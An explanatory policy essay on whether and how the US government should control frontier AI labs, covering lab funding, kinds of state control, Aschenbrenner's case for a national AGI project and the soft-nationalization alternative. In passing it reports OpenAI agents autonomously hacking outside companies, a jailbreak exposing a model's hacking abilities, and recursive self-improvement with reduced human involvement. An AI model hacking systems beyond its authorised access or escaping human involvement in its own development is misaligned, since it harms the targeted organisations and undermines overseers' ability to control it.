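# Government control of frontier AI labs and the fog of war in national security planning for AGI

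## Who builds frontier AI, and what state control can mean

Private companies known as frontier labs, most of them American, train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. A growing number of writers and officials, mostly in the United States, argue that the government should do more to secure and direct the labs' work, because they expect the next generations of AI to matter greatly to national security. Others respond that the government would do this badly, that it should not do it at all, or that the main danger is concentrating all the work in one project. Officials will probably have to decide before anyone can tell them with confidence what the systems can do or how quickly they are improving.

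### The companies and their money

There are roughly five frontier labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Lists of American-owned labs usually include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese lab. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group can draw on the profits of large parent companies, while the others need a great deal of outside money.

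Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a concurrent private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or about $1.1 trillion without them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* lists Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as large shareholders, and the chipmaker Nvidia as the buyer of $10 billion of the privately sold shares.

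OpenAI is still a private company. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to it, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The valuation in that headline dates from November and rests on unnamed sources. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, took part in the November round, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. xAI took $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain and has merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Amazon and Nvidia hold stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the two compete fiercely. The investors named in these reports include Gulf firms but not the US government.

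The labs have also committed to large amounts of future spending. Anthropic's prospectus lists more than $70 billion of computing purchases and leases due within twelve months, and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A state that bought the company would take on those commitments.

Nuclear weapons were developed in nearly the opposite way. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the government funded it from the start and owned the results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons, spaceflight and telecommunications because the American state has had little part in developing AI. The only binding federal rule aimed at frontier development was a 2023 executive order that required companies to share safety test results for large models, and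 it lasted until January 2025.

The technologies also differ. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and uses plants that outsiders can observe, while the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Businesses did not rely on the Manhattan Project for everyday work such as payroll. Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each in September 2026, and a government that took over the lab would inherit all of them.

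### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse uses a stricter definition that requires parity in every cognitive area. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, each contributor chose a definition, and most chose something like a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. A system that outdoes most programmers and lawyers but cannot run a research program might count as AGI for one official but not for another, so two officials could start the same AGI-triggered plan years apart.

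Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Since autumn 2026, the Trump administration has also used the word for AI in general, as in its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies. An official who uses the word may therefore mean AI products already on sale.

Many of those who expect superintelligence soon think it will come through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, so each round could take less time than the one before. Engineers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes it as AI systems helping to build more capable successors, potentially with less human involvement. People disagree about how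 fast the loop would run and whether chip shortages or slow experiments would hold it back.

Thieves could target a lab's model weights or its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model, though running it still takes many chips. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab train better models with the same computing power. A thief can use these methods to train the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will become outdated. An engineer can also memorize some of the methods and leave the lab with them.

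### Four meanings of "control"

People who argue about state control of AI often mean different things by it: owning a company, directing its research, vetoing a release, or guarding its premises and secrets. A hypothetical lab, Larkfield, illustrates how much these differ. It employs 2,000 people, trains one frontier model a year and sells access to it.

Suppose that a public fund buys a tenth of Larkfield in non-voting shares. The state then owns part of the company, and taxpayers gain if it prospers, but the state cannot direct the research, stop a launch or enter the building. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends roughly this arrangement, with a ring-fenced fund holding the shares and voting rights capped or suspended. It also notes reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, which would be worth about $62 billion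 at the November valuation. President Trump became more receptive to the general idea in June 2026, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The state can direct a lab's research without owning any shares in it. For example, the defense department could become Larkfield's largest customer, under a contract that set which systems the lab builds and in what order. The state could also compel labs to follow its direction. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that, read literally, the act would let him make labs accept defense contracts and reserve so much computing power for one government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The result would resemble a takeover,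 without any transfer of shares. Whether a president could do this in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts, is contested.

A veto is narrower, because an official who holds one can keep Larkfield's new model off the market but can do nothing else. The US government came close to this in June 2026, without owning Anthropic. Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos, and strict export controls led it to pull both offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). There was no standing procedure for where to send such a warning, and Amazon had taken this one to the Treasury secretary, who knew about Mythos because large banks planned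 to use it.

Some writers would make the veto permanent through a golden share, a special share that lets a government block certain decisions. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for golden shares that would apply when public safety is at stake. Testing a model is a weaker power than a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

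Even a firm veto over releases does not cover the months before a release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that insiders could misuse an unreleased model, or it could leak to adversaries. She favors assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, whether or not a launch is near.

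The fourth meaning of state control is guarding. The state could vet Larkfield's staff, watch its networks for foreign intruders and put soldiers at the gates of its data centers, while the company kept deciding what to train and sell. This is probably the easiest of the four to defend to a skeptic of government, because Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the think tank RAND found that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

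In practice, one kind of control tends to lead to another. A government that vets a lab's staff has some say in who does the research, and one that supplies most of a lab's revenue seldom needs a formal veto. These roles can also conflict. Kalash warns that a government with a stake in a lab may become less willing to investigate it or enforce liability rules against it. He also stretches "nationalization" to cover equity stakes, procurement and export controls, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. In the stricter and more useful sense, nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets into state ownership. Growing control through contracts, rules and security demands, without ownership, is called soft nationalization.

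### The fog of war

In *On War*, published posthumously from 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that three quarters of the factors on which action in war depends lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. The exact phrase "fog of war" came later. Soldiers now use it to mean a commander's uncertainty about his own side's capabilities as well as the enemy's strength and intentions.

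For officials who plan for AGI, the fog of war is uncertainty about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, whether they are safe, and what rivals have. Much of this uncertainty is about their own side's AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers. Officials learn of them later still. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, a judgment that outsiders cannot easily check. Hastings-Woodhouse also quotes Anthropic's view that building advanced AI that poses little risk could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

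Uncertainty about rivals may do harm even if the feared capability never arrives. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the means of a disarming first strike could still attack to prevent it. Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow, murky one. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. His objection has force because Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, and competitors in a hurry have less reason to be open with one another.

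### Why the question is now practical

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model at that level as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra took control of the computer running a hardened web browser after the browser opened a single file. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, only in February. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged its safeguards good enough for release, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

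The labs' leaders have since asked for outside limits. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He would let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and he delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He called that delay very substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This narrow gap also makes it hard for a government to act on one lab alone, since halting it for a few months could give another lab the lead. Hours after Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Executives have commercial reasons to want rules that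 bind their rivals, so these statements are weaker evidence than the test results. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had already made legislation more likely.

### The four positions

Supporters of a government-led project want a single AGI effort under state direction, whether or not the state owns the companies involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known essay on the idea. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for full public ownership because he believes oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Others expect or prefer gradual control, in which the state adds contracts, security requirements and powers over releases as the need becomes clear. Adam Thierer argues for keeping AI in private hands in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*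 (2026). He says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management, and that the United States should reject the current ones. Opponents of a single AGI project object to merging the labs, whoever would run the project, and some of them would accept strict regulation of several competing labs.

Values explain part of this disagreement, but much of it is about facts that evidence could settle. If labs cannot keep out foreign intelligence services on their own, the case for leaving them alone weakens. If government agencies cannot hire and keep people who understand the systems, a state-run project looks reckless, and even a release veto may do little more than delay a release. Control by degrees depends on officials seeing a danger in time to respond and having the legal power to do so, either under existing law or through new legislation from Congress.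 All four camps also have to plan around conflicting forecasts of AGI.

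## The case for a government-led AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a government-led AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He writes that he almost never favors heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he took the same view of AGI until he joined an AI lab. He thinks that the labs are good at turning academic science into products, but that they are still startups and shouldn't be expected to handle superintelligence. He gives five main reasons, which justify different amounts of state control.

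### The premises

The argument starts with military power. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to compress a decade of AI progress into a year and soon transform weapons. A lead of a few months could then decide a war, and he thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He grants that superintelligence will have civilian uses, but points out that nuclear physics had them too. The government's first task would be defensive, such as protecting the nuclear deterrent from stealthy drone swarms and critical networks from superhuman hackers. The military argument depends heavily on speed, because if AI improves over decades, rivals will have time to copy each advance and a lead of a few months will matter much less.

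Aschenbrenner also believes that startups cannot keep their work from spies. If stealing a lab's weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a private company probably could not stop it. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified information, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical security that only the government can provide for data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report on how to set up such a project, describes all the frontier labs as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party already. Aschenbrenner says that security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project. That seems too strong, even if the labs are as exposed as he thinks, because the government could impose all these measures on the hypothetical Larkfield and still let the company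 decide what to train.

Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks such a person could plausibly overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The state, by contrast, has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have held for hundreds of years. The labs' special governance structures, he writes, collapsed the first time they were tested. He probably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost most of its members when he returned days later.

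The nuclear comparison is awkward for Aschenbrenner. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and that polls find most Americans are uncomfortable with this. She sees a similar danger in company heads who decide alone whether to release a powerful model. Putting superintelligence under state control would not by itself prevent one person from controlling it. Automation could also weaken a check that Aschenbrenner relies on, since a president whose forces ran on AI might not need generals who could refuse orders.

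Aschenbrenner rejects regulation mainly because he thinks it would be too slow. He accepts that safety standards and careful evaluations might be appropriate if AI developed gradually. But in an intelligence explosion, the situation would change every week, and someone would have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data, such as whether to delay a training run when a rival may have stolen the weights. Private labs would make these decisions under commercial pressure. A leading lab might want to use some of its lead for safety work, but it would need its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 suggests that a lab will sometimes slow down alone, though perhaps not for long enough. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would make these decisions competently either.

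Finally, he argues that only a state can manage the international danger. A lab cannot defend its data centers against a military attack, negotiate a treaty, or stop Iran and North Korea from building weapons with superintelligence of their own. This is probably his least controversial premise, but governments can do much of this work without building AI. The United States, for example, already restricts exports of advanced chips without running the companies that design them. The premise supports a government project only if one also accepts his claim that enforcement will need superintelligence, to shut down rogue systems and to harden the country against new kinds of attack.

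### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that the government will end up in charge of AGI in some form, whether or not anyone likes it. He also recommends a government project as the only sane choice among bad options.

The prediction that the government will lead an AGI project rests on fewer assumptions than the recommendation that it should. The prediction could come true even if the labs were secure enough and the government ran the project badly. Officials have to come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that superintelligence is close and will decide wars. He expects this belief to spread the way alarm about Covid did in early 2020, when leaders dismissed the threat for weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. A frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a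 lab could bring about the change.

The recommendation holds only if superintelligence is near and militarily decisive, the labs cannot secure and control it with lighter forms of help, and the government is at least as good as the labs at making hard decisions quickly. The last condition has the least support. Aschenbrenner calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question and says that hardly anyone has worked on it. He mostly compares the project with startups left to themselves, and says much less about private labs under close supervision, the alternative many officials would try first.

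He argues that if a government project is inevitable, an early start is better, because officials would have a couple of years to tighten security, learn the subject and build a merged lab that works. This makes sense if the project is inevitable, but if it is only likely, preparing for it could make it more likely. Someone who thinks the project is a mistake would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of a better-organized one.

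Sam Altman has taken nearly the opposite position. He has some sympathy for the recommendation but doubts the prediction. On February 28, 2026, he answered questions on X about OpenAI's new contract to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. He said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. He wanted a close partnership between governments and the companies, which he called "super important", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. Altman was defending the contract against critics, including some of his own employees, so he had reason to stress his respect for elected government. His remark shows that the idea has some appeal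 inside the labs, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would agree to join such a project.

Others raise nationalization for different reasons. Alex Karp, the head of defense software company Palantir, warned that an industry that takes white-collar jobs while snubbing the military will bring nationalization on itself, according to Futurism. That would be a political punishment rather than a plan for handling superintelligence. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to expropriate the companies without rescuing their owners. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, and Aschenbrenner's project would complete that process.

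### The form he expects

Aschenbrenner expects the project to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he allows that it might be literal nationalization, with researchers working for the military. The government, the labs and the large cloud companies might form a joint venture, for example through defense contracts, and the labs would then merge "voluntarily". He puts that word in quotation marks and compares the merger to the "voluntary" safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023, so he evidently expects some pressure.

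A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he also wants it to act as a check on the project. He notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

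He would also bring in allies, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Britain would be included for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO democracies for their industry. A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would be offered a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses. This offer is modeled on Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

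Under Aschenbrenner's plan, companies would return to civilian work once the initial danger had passed. Boeing built the B-29 bomber in a wartime program that cost more than the Manhattan Project, then worked with the military on the B-47 and B-52, and later used the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner argues that his plan gives companies an unusually large role in developing a weapon of mass destruction, since private firms may make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one.

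The Boeing comparison makes the plan sound easier than it would be. The military was the natural customer for heavy bombers, so it could shape the product through its orders, whereas the frontier labs earn money from many businesses and consumers. A contract alone would give the government much less leverage over them. The plan also defers the details of merging rival labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* is more cautious. After a year of work on how to set up and secure a national project, it concludes that doing so would not be easy.

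### The two nearest official steps

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, came close to endorsing a government-led AGI project. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to racing to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

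The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with money to pay for them. It also proposed that Congress direct the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to items that AI depends on. This is the highest priority in the system that ranks defense orders, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the Commission offered no specific funding plan.

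These measures would fund and speed up the race, but they omit most of what Aschenbrenner thinks makes a government project necessary. The recommendation would not merge the labs or move researchers to a secure site, and it does not specify who would command the finished system. Its definition of AGI is also confused. The commissioners describe systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then add that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second, so an official running the program would not know when it had succeeded.

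The Genesis Mission has a firmer legal basis but a different goal. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the energy secretary must combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI tools in one platform for researchers to train scientific models, test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them.

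The Genesis Mission order does not mention AGI. Companies can take part through research agreements and must meet security rules when they use the platform, but they keep their own labs and models. The energy department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to Lindsay McKenzie (2025) of the American Institute of Physics. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) names the Apollo program as the inspiration, which suits a scientific campaign better than a secret weapons program would.

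The order provides no new money, and much of the work depends on what Congress appropriates. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports federal commitments of more than $5 billion, and more than $800 million from partners. In July 2026 the energy department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) says AI developers have since pledged $2.4 billion of computing power. Genesis could give the government useful experience with large AI systems, but it would need a new purpose, much more money, and power over the labs to become the project that Aschenbrenner describes.

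### How well the Manhattan Project comparison holds up

Officials like to compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recounts. Aschenbrenner uses the comparison partly to predict that the government will be late and clumsy, and the history supports that prediction.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the work, waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, the month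 the United States entered the Second World War. According to Aschenbrenner, Szilard believed that the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year. A president has far more freedom to take over an industry during a war than on the basis of a forecast, so a peacetime government might well wait longer.

The comparison of costs is less helpful to Aschenbrenner's case. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo program's at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Aschenbrenner gives 0.4 percent for both, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Berg and Ho count all of NASA's funding, which probably explains the difference.

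The $5 billion for Genesis is small by any of these figures, at about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. Private AI spending is much larger. The New Atlantis puts the investment committed to Stargate, a data center venture, at roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic's computing purchases and leases due within twelve months come to more than half of the Manhattan Project's peak. In 1942 only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb, but investors are already paying for frontier AI. The case for a government project therefore has to rest on security and command rather than a lack of money.

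The Manhattan Project also had a better-defined goal than an AGI project would. By 1942 physicists knew roughly why an atomic bomb should work. They had to produce enough of the right uranium or plutonium and bring it together fast enough to explode, and a single test in July 1945 showed that they had succeeded. Nobody can write a similar specification for AGI, or say which training run, if any, would produce it. The managers of an AGI project could therefore spend their whole budget without knowing whether they were nearly finished, and Congress would struggle to tell slow progress from failure.

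The government also had a monopoly on the bomb, and it could not easily get one over a product already on sale. Gibbons points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government launches it, while the harm from AI can come later, when many people misuse a model a company has released. A secure site in the desert would protect the project's own weights but do little about models the public already had, so the government would still need rules for companies outside the project.

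### What a project on that scale could train

In a July 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho estimated that the largest training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations). That is roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and 500 times as many as the largest run at the time took. They did not present the estimate as a forecast or a recommendation.

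They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool the private sector's computing power and spend the same share of GDP as Apollo at its peak, for three years. Their first calculation runs as follows:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The first set of parentheses adds up three years of purchases, assuming that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. The H100, the Nvidia chip used as a yardstick, provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips average 40 percent of their top speed. The final 2 accounts for a less precise number format, which doubles the chips' speed. With spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, which was half of Apollo's, the same calculation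 gives about 6 × 10²⁸ operations.

As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They found that a single site would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could manage this because developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the Defense Production Act could give the project's orders priority.

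The two methods agree closely, which means private companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as an Apollo-sized budget would. The government could mainly add consolidation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, letting it reach a given training scale about a year sooner. They put the gain from the full project at about two years. Either gain would help in a close race, but private companies could match the project's training runs before long.

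The date in their estimate is also becoming harder to meet. The estimate assumed three years of purchases before the end of 2027, but a project that started in December 2026 would have only one. Such a project could probably reach the estimated size on time only by taking over chips companies had already bought. Berg and Ho add other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and cut off its chip supply. Demand on this scale could push up prices. Engineers would also need time for smaller trial runs, because a jump of three orders of magnitude could lead to many expensive mistakes.

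### His forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner forecast that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, after the first really frightening demonstrations of AI, such as AI that hacks critical systems on its own. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs then signed an open letter urging the industry to slow down. It also cites a September poll in which most respondents wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

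He was largely right about the alarm, at least among the public and some members of Congress, but less right about what it would lead to. He expected frightened officials to ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, but Ansari wants to stop the race rather than have the government win it. The administration doesn't want to build AGI itself either. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the AI task force Trump created in October, described the government's role as "the cop on the beat" and said it should not hold developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

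He thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration was fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger, but it has not been so far. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but he did not say that a state was behind it.

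He expected the project itself to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. That period has only just begun, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a merged lab or of a core team at a secure site, and Anthropic and OpenAI remain independent companies. He also wrote that the national security state would become heavily involved "in one form or another". On that looser reading, OpenAI's contract for classified networks and the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June could both count. But planners learn very little from a forecast that any large contract can satisfy, so a merger, a secure site and money from Congress are a better test.

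By that test, a project before the end of 2027 looks unlikely, because the executive branch is not asking for one and Congress would have to find enormous sums quickly. Whether one will start by the end of 2028 is harder to predict, since his own examples show how fast a government can move once it is frightened. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029. If AI develops on that schedule but the government acts later than he expects, it would step in at the very end. He warns that rivals would already have stolen the weights and secrets by then.

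## The case for control by degrees

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, agree with Aschenbrenner that fears about national security will draw the US government into frontier AI, but they doubt that it will merge the labs into one project. In August 2024, two months after his essay appeared, they predicted that the government would increase its control over the labs one measure at a time, a process they called soft nationalization. They said they were forecasting this process, not recommending it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed giving the state some of the same powers.

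### Why Cheng and Katzke doubt a takeover

Supporters of control by degrees think the government can probably get what it wants from AI labs without owning one. Officials care most about a few uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons development, and about keeping the technology from China. They have little reason to run a chatbot business. Owning a lab would bring legal and political trouble without giving them much more control over the uses that worry them.

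Cheng and Katzke also expect policymakers to worry that merging the labs would threaten the American lead, because it would remove competition and reduce the variety of approaches the labs try. The companies' size is another obstacle. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and were building frontier models into the rest of their businesses, so a government could not easily take over a company's lab and leave the rest of the business intact. This obstacle has since grown, with Anthropic alone worth around $1.3 trillion by early December 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

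These reasons would count for less in an emergency. A government that thought superintelligence was about to decide a war would tolerate a stock market crash and look hard for a way around the legal problems. Cheng and Katzke accept that full nationalization could come as a last resort. Their forecast therefore depends on how frightened officials become and how quickly. They suggest that government involvement would grow over two to five years, which is slower than the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner expects.

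Cheng and Katzke's label is also rather loose. Many industries are subject to inspections and have government contracts, and nobody calls them nationalized. They concede that the term fits the milder measures poorly.

### The levers, from weakest to strongest

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures, which they call policy levers. Eight of the most widely discussed appear below, ordered roughly by how much each would restrict a lab's freedom.

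| Lever | What the state gains | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Early notice of big training runs, new capabilities and accidents | Staff time and some secrecy |
| Pre-release access | Its own test results before the public has the model | Some time before each launch, and control over what outsiders learn |
| Procurement terms | A say over the models it buys | Freedom to set its own terms, unless it gives up the sales |
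| Security rules | Better protection of weights and secrets from foreign spies | Money, and the easy sharing of work among researchers |
| Personnel vetting | A say in who does the research | Some foreign staff, and months of waiting for clearances |
| Release veto | The power to keep a dangerous model off the market | Any certainty that it can sell what it has trained |
| Board seats | Knowledge of the lab's plans, and votes on them, before training starts | The privacy of its strategy, and its independence if the state holds most seats |
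| Ownership | A share of the profits, and full command if the shares carry enough votes | Future profits, and possibly the right to run itself |

The order is rough because each lever can be mild or severe. Reporting might mean an annual summary or an official stationed inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and a similar inspector at the hypothetical Larkfield could learn of a dangerous model months before any pre-release test. The force of procurement terms depends on the customer's share of the company's revenue. Larkfield could refuse the Pentagon's terms if the Pentagon supplied 3 percent of its revenue, but probably not if the share were 40 percent.

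Vetting could hurt a lab more than a veto that officials never use. Suppose a third of Larkfield's 2,000 employees are foreign citizens and clearances take a year. Larkfield would have to keep more than 600 people away from its most sensitive work for that year, while competitors that didn't have to vet their staff kept working as usual.

The stronger forms of control have American precedents, though mostly from financial rescues. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, and in 2009 it took a majority stake in General Motors. These companies were failing and needed public money. A frontier lab with eager investors would have much less reason to cooperate.

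Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to pull several levers at once in a crisis, and they illustrate this with invented scenarios. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, and posts liaison officers in the labs to identify whom the restrictions should cover. In another, set in 2029, American spies learn that China has swarms of autonomous drones. The US government then demands security clearances, controls the export of research, takes seats on the labs' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. Each measure can make the next one easier. For example, liaison officers who know the staff could also help vet them.

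Only their third scenario, set in 2035, ends in a full takeover, and the company taken over is a biotech startup whose AI makes it easy to design bioweapons. A startup is far easier to buy than Google, so the example is weak evidence of how a government would take over a frontier lab.

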